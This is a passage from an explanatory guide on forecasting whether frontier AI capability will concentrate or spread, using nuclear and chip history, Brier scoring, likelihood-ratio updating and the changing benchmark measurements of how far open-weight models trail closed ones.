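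AI models also go out of date quickly, while a simple atomic bomb remains dangerous for decades. Kennedy said in 1963 that a country new to nuclear weapons might, after 10 or 15 tests, have a weapon far weaker than the superpowers' but still two or three times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

But some parts of a nuclear force also became obsolete quickly. According to the 1963 estimate, the cost of advanced weapons and missiles, and of keeping them up to date, would deter most European countries. Britain had already decided not to develop its own strategic missile. Competition at the AI frontier resembles the race to keep nuclear forces up to date, or the race to build chip plants. An AI system that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be more like a simple nuclear bomb.

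Motives also differ. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons saw good reasons not to, whereas a company that can build a leading AI model can usually expect to sell it. Cost should therefore matter more in determining who builds leading AI models than it did in determining who built nuclear weapons, and the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence that few companies will build leading models.

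### Choosing cases without choosing the answer

These three technologies are well documented partly because their outcomes were striking. Historians have written much more about the predicted nuclear powers that never appeared than about forecasts that came true without surprising anyone. A collection of famous cases will therefore overrepresent dramatically wrong forecasts.

Even a single case can support either side, depending on what the forecaster counts.

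| Technology | What stayed or became concentrated | What spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The largest arsenals | The knowledge and materials for a simple bomb |
| Chips | Making the most advanced ones | Designing and using them |
| Computers | The largest data centres | Owning a computer |

Nuclear forecasts also erred in the opposite direction. Yusuf reports that in August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Forecasters expected too much diffusion when predicting how many countries would follow and too little when predicting how soon the first rival would catch up, and both questions also arise for AI.

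Experts can also share a view of history without noticing it. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of proliferation* that American nuclear experts and policymakers shared one he calls the "proliferation paradigm", so they tended to imagine change as faster or more intense versions of earlier policies. A forecaster who treats AI as the next nuclear technology risks adopting that view along with the facts about nuclear history.

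One way to avoid choosing cases that fit a favoured answer is to write down a selection rule before looking at any outcomes. The rule might admit every technology since 1945 in which reaching the frontier required a large investment, an older level of performance became cheaper, and someone published a dated forecast. The forecaster would also define the outcome in advance, for example as the number of independent producers at the frontier ten years later. A colleague who doesn't know which answer the forecaster favours could then draw up the list. Without such a rule, a forecaster can too easily support concentration by adding large passenger jets, which two companies dominate, or spread by adding DNA sequencing, which thousands of laboratories can now do.

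Three cases are too few to give a reliable base rate, the share of similar cases that ended a certain way. If we count nuclear weapons and chips as technologies whose frontier stayed with a few producers, and computers as one that spread, then two of the three stayed concentrated. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which makes it three of five, or 60 percent. The 90 percent interval around that estimate is about 25 to 90 percent.

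Reclassifying a single technology changes the estimate a lot. It rises to 80 percent if we count computers as a case of concentration because of modern data centres, or falls to 40 percent if we instead count nuclear weapons as a case of spread because the number of nuclear states grew from four to nine. The hundreds of nuclear assessments don't make the estimate much more reliable, since they concern the same few countries, treaties and alliances. A base rate like this should move a forecaster's starting probability very little.

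## Recording, scoring and updating predictions

A starting probability is useful later only if the forecaster wrote it down, together with the rules for judging it. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it.

### What to write down

The entry below is for the prediction about open models' lag in early 2027. Someone who thought the prediction would probably fail might have written this entry in December 2026.

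| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | From January to June 2027, the best open-weight model will trail the closed frontier by an average of nine months or more |
| Probability | 35 percent, on 15 December 2026 |
| Date | Data up to 30 June 2027, scored on 31 July |
| Source and version | Epoch Capabilities Index under the strict rule, in the edition available on 31 July, with the early 2026 lag recalculated from the same edition |
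| Missing data | If Epoch AI hasn't scored the leading open model, use the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and ask whether the lag has grown by half since early 2026. If that is missing too, cancel the prediction |
| What would change the forecaster's mind | If Kimi K4 comes out by the end of March and matches a closed model less than six months old, lower the probability to 15 percent |

The edition matters because Epoch AI revises old scores. GPT-4, for example, had 126 points in the October 2025 data, but Globaia, a website that charts the index, showed it at 122 in November 2026.

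The rule for missing data matters most just after a source changes its method. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) keeps a public gallery of language models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in October, he kept the old scores in separate fields with their date and entered "N/A" for any model without a new score, even if it had an old one. On 2 November, only 15 of the 87 gallery models with a page on the Artificial Analysis site had a new score.

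Forecasters should also decide in advance which scores to leave out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* excluded the small model Solar Mini because it scores higher on today's tests than models that were clearly stronger when it came out. The exclusion is sensible and the page explains it, but if two forecasters were competing, the loser could fairly object to one made after the scores were known.

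In the last item of the entry, the forecaster commits in advance to counting a particular result as evidence against their view. Without this commitment, they could easily dismiss an early release of Kimi K4 as a special case.

### A prediction that fell due on 3 December 2026

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin of Doubleword plotted how many months the best open model trailed the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on about 3 December. When he repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks individually, the average gap stayed almost constant, at just under five months.

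The difference came largely from coding. Open models had gone from 15 months behind on the coding index to a month or two behind, while the gap on most other benchmarks had grown moderately. There was already reason in June to distrust the line, because the remaining coding gap was too small to keep pulling the overall gap down at the same rate.

On the day itself, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka used, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

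Raschka also gives a lag of 64 days, counted back from 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. The right number for this prediction is 93 days, because Dborin's method counts back from the date in question, 3 December, which was 29 days after the release.

### Why the two used different indexes

Both measurements use data from Artificial Analysis, but Raschka's comes from a separate index, not a newer version of Dborin's. The Intelligence Index is meant to compare the latest models, so Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones. The version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists seven revisions between August and November 2026 alone. Dborin didn't say which version his line referred to.

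Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, its largest revision, came out on 28 October. Private questions or hidden answers accounted for 60 percent of the new score, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index the same day to place models released since November 2022 on one scale. Raschka chose the Progress Index because the Intelligence Index's tests change between versions. Globaia stopped using the Intelligence Index for its chart because version 5 covered only the newest models and couldn't show progress since 2023.

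Comparing the same two models before and after a revision shows how much the tests alone can change the gap.

| Version | Closed model | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, April 2026 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | 6 points |
| 4.1, June 2026 | GPT-5.5: 55 | Kimi K2.6: 43 | 12 points |
| 4.3, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 points |
| 5.0, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 points |

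The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and the June scores from its announcement of version 4.1 (2026). In each pair of rows, the gap grew although neither model had changed. Someone who measured the gap in mid-October and again in November would have reported that it had quadrupled.

IT之家 attributes the jump in October to private questions, which remove the advantage of preparing for public ones. This probably explains part of the jump, since open models had already done worse on held-out tests. But version 5 also added harder scientific work and a coding test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. The scores don't show how much of the nine-point change came from the private questions and how much from the harder tasks.

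The same index can also support opposite headlines. About a week after the rebuild, the news site PYMNTS wrote that the gap between open and closed models had "narrowed again". On version 5, the best downloadable model had scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5, and the gap fell to 12 when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. But a reader who remembered the earlier gap of three points would have said that it had widened.

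Some revisions barely change the scores. In August the company changed the models that grade certain answers, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most scores moved by less than a point. The forecaster can check a revision's effect by comparing the scores of models that have results on both versions.

### Joining one version to the next

There is no simple way to convert version 4.3 scores to version 5 scores. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored nine points lower on version 5, so adding the same number to every old score would give the wrong version 5 score for at least one of them.

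Item response theory, which Epoch AI and CAISI used to estimate the lag, is a better method. If every model does badly on a new test, it rates the test as hard rather than lowering its estimates of the models' ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, uses the method to compare models that never took the same benchmark.

The blogger datamager (2026) tried the idea on old Artificial Analysis leaderboards recovered from the Internet Archive. One version change had moved the published scores by about 30 percent on average, but the same models' scores stayed within about 1 percent on the blogger's linked scale. The blogger hadn't published the code, so others couldn't easily check the result.

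Linking gives each model one overall ability score, so if open models are weak specifically on unfamiliar questions, that score averages the weakness with their strengths. A forecaster who cares about unfamiliar work should track a held-out test separately.

An index can also drop a test that is still hard. The blogger estimated that, of six tests in the index, one had already become too easy to be useful, one would remain useful until about October 2026, two until early 2027, and two past 2028. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had dropped or replaced all six. A prediction for 2028 therefore needs to name a substitute source, even if its first source looks durable.

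### A fair verdict on the forecast

The prediction of a zero gap failed. A strict scorer might cancel it, because nobody knows how the best models of December would have scored on the version Dborin used in June. Cancelling makes sense when the possible substitutes for that version lead to different verdicts, but here they all show a gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind on the Progress Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on version 5, almost 20 points more than Kimi's. Even on version 4.3, which was much more favorable to Kimi, Kimi was three points behind before Fable 5.2 came out.

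Dborin's other result, the flat average lag of just under five months, has not been scored. Testing it would require repeating the calculation on the same 18 benchmarks. Raschka's 93 days is closer to five months than to zero, but it is the lag on one combined index, not an average of 18 lags.

Dborin gave his readers the evidence against the line and concluded that the "open source apocalypse" might not happen yet, so it would also be unfair to treat him as a confident forecaster who got it wrong. We know that the line missed, but we can't score his judgment because he gave no probability for either result.

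The exact date could have mattered with a different threshold. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so a prediction that open models would trail by "no more than three months" would have succeeded on 1 December and failed on 3 December. The models had not changed in those two days, which is another reason to use several readings.

### The Brier score

If Dborin had given a probability, the usual way to score it would be the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single prediction it is

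(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave the zero gap a 10 percent chance would score 0.01, and one who gave it 90 percent would score 0.81. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

Exaggerating doesn't help. Suppose a forecaster really believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The score they should expect is

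q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70 percent and a worse score of 0.30 from reporting 100 percent.

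To compare two people, we average their scores over the same predictions. The figures here are invented.

| Prediction | Outcome | Ana's forecast and score | Ben's forecast and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models trail by nine months or more | No | 40%, 0.160 | 10%, 0.010 |
| Eight or more companies are near the top | No | 5%, 0.003 | 30%, 0.090 |
| A closed model leads all year | Yes | 90%, 0.010 | 60%, 0.160 |
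| Average | | 0.058 | 0.087 |

Ana did better overall, although Ben was much closer on the first question. Three questions are too few to show that she is the better forecaster, and one surprisingly strong open model could have reversed the last answer and put Ben ahead.

A forecaster's average score also needs a benchmark, because always answering "no" can score well, as it would have for questions about nuclear weapons. A simple benchmark is to give every departure from today's situation a 10 percent chance. Forecasts that don't score better than this add nothing to the assumption that things will stay as they are.

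The Brier score does not reflect how far the outcome was from the predicted value. Someone who gave a 90 percent probability to a lag of zero would score 0.81 whether the true lag was three days or three years. For a lag or a count, it is better to give probabilities for several ranges, such as under two months, two to four, four to eight, and longer. The forecaster then scores each range as a separate yes-or-no prediction and adds up the results, so that the record includes uncertainty about the size of the lag.

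### Updating with likelihood ratios

A forecaster shouldn't have to wait until a prediction's due date to learn something. Suppose Ana thinks concentration and diffusion are equally likely. If capability is concentrating, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that open models' lag will be longer in early 2027 than a year before. If capability is spreading, she puts the chance at 30 percent, because a late release could still lengthen the lag temporarily. Then the lag turns out to be longer.

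The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. To update, she multiplies the odds she started with by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Even odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds are 2 to 1 in favour of concentration, which is a probability of 67 percent. If she had started at 20 percent, or 1 to 4, she would now be at 2 to 4, or 33 percent.

Her two probabilities are judgments, and the result depends on them. If she had thought the chances were 50 and 40 percent, the same observation would have moved her estimate only to 56 percent. She should therefore write them down before looking at the data, when she doesn't yet know which numbers would favor her view.

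By this method, Doubleword's missed date is almost no evidence for concentration. Its forecast of diffusion was bold, so a gap above zero on 3 December was very likely under either view, say 98 percent if capability was concentrating and 90 percent if it was spreading. The ratio is about 1.09, which moves even odds to 52 percent for concentration.

The calculation assumes that one of the two claims is true. Suppose Ana adds a third claim, that the lag will stay about the same with random ups and downs, and thinks a longer reading has a 45 percent chance if that claim is true. If she starts by giving each claim a one-third probability, she ends with 44 percent for concentration, 33 percent for no change and 22 percent for diffusion. Concentration is still the most likely, but the 67 percent she got from considering only two claims was too high.

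### When several estimates are really one

Suppose three organisations report a longer lag, one using Epoch AI's index, one using METR's task lengths, and one using the Progress Index. If Ana doubles her odds for each report, they become 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent.

That would be right only if the three estimates could go wrong independently, but they all compare largely the same models over the same months. If Moonshot released its next model late, all three would show a longer lag, even if capability was spreading.

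Agreement between two estimates of the lag is some reassurance that neither contains an arithmetic mistake, but it is much less informative about the cause of the lag. The press often treats such agreement as confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) described Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months as in line with Epoch AI's four months. Epoch AI's figure would have been six months under its stricter rule.

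Ana can handle the overlap by estimating how likely each later estimate is, given the ones she has already seen. Once the first index shows a longer lag, she might put the probability that the second agrees at 90 percent under concentration and 80 percent under diffusion. For the third, the probabilities might be 95 and 90 percent.

| Estimate | Ratio if independent | Ratio given the earlier ones |
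|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 1.13 |
| Third | 2 | 1.06 |
| Final probability of concentration | 89% | 70% |

The extra estimates should move her forecast by three percentage points instead of 22. She would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the least that any frontier developer spent on research. Even that figure isn't fully independent of the lag, because a shortage of chips could affect both.

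### How often to update

Updating a prediction once a quarter is enough while it is a year or more from its due date. Closed models have taken the lead from each other about every seven weeks, so a quarter usually brings some news. A fixed date also stops the forecaster from looking only after a result they like. They should update at once, however, if an event they named in the record happens, such as an early release of Kimi K4.

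Some changes provide no new information because anyone could have predicted them, such as the rise in Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag until the next good open release. Forecasters who become pessimistic about open models every autumn and optimistic after every launch are overreacting. If they can already tell which way their probability will move next month, they should move it now.

Forecasters should keep every probability they give, including the ones they later revise. Suppose someone gives an event 35 percent for five months, drops to 5 percent for the final month, and the event doesn't happen. Scoring only the last probability gives a Brier score of 0.0025. Averaging the six monthly scores gives about 0.10, which better reflects how useful the forecast was while the answer was still uncertain.

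### Telling a new trend from noise

Before interpreting a change, the forecaster should compare it with the usual variation. Raschka's article gives the release-day lag of several well-known open models on the Progress Index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. These four lags average 90 days, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 30 days.

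The lag improved by 31 days from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, which is ordinary variation. These figures suggest that a lag of roughly 30 to 150 days at the next release would also be unremarkable. They are only a rough guide, because they cover four models chosen for their prominence, but they show that a straight line through the last two points would be worthless as a forecast.

Noise in a single measurement can also look like acceleration. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader two months earlier. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The jump might have been real or a statistical accident.

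METR's later study of Anthropic offers stronger evidence of a change. As Globaia summarises it, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A ratio of 1, which would mean no change, is well below that interval.

Even so, the cause is uncertain, and the data are consistent with either a single jump or an acceleration that will continue. Including other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Testing for concentration would require the same comparison for followers, which is missing, because the gap may not grow if they have sped up too.

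The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows why recording numerical predictions is useful. Globaia reports that in August even the group's most bullish forecaster put the chance of progress as fast as METR reported in November at less than 4 percent. After that report, all six authors expected an AI system to match the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when something they rated so unlikely happens, unless they doubt the measurement.

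A break in a trend is more convincing if the forecaster named its date beforehand, because anyone can search noisy data for a point where the trend seems to change. If open models' lag starts to grow in 2027, a forecaster who predicted it from the chip rule of 19 November has better evidence than one who notices the change afterwards and then looks for a cause.

### Existing forecasts and their results

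Several people have made forecasts about who will have advanced AI, but most can't yet be scored.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vipra and Korinek: one or a few producers at the frontier | 2023 | No date | Can't be scored without a number and a date |
| State of AI Report: a Chinese developer leads a major leaderboard | 2025 | 2026 | Succeeded in July, on one task |
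| Doubleword: the open-closed gap reaches zero | June 2026 | 3 December 2026 | Failed |
| McGuire: an American lead of years if the US fully closes the loopholes in its chip controls | 2026 | No date | Condition not met |
| Tom's Hardware: Chinese models fall as much as nine months behind | 2026 | No date | Pending |
| AI Futures Project, via Globaia: if one company automates its research, China could probably steal the method and follow within months | November 2026 | No date | Condition not met |

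The list isn't complete, and forecasting sites such as Metaculus and surveys of experts may have other predictions. Only two of these six had come due, which doesn't give either side a track record. Both were predictions that followers would do well. One came true because a lead on a single leaderboard was enough, and the other failed because it required a tie with the best closed model overall.

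None of the six gives a numerical probability or the number of developers expected at the frontier on a particular date. A four-month lag would be compatible with the forecast of a lag of "as much as" nine months. Its author could make the forecast testable by giving, for example, a 60 percent chance that the best Chinese model will trail by at least eight months on the Progress Index on 30 June 2027.
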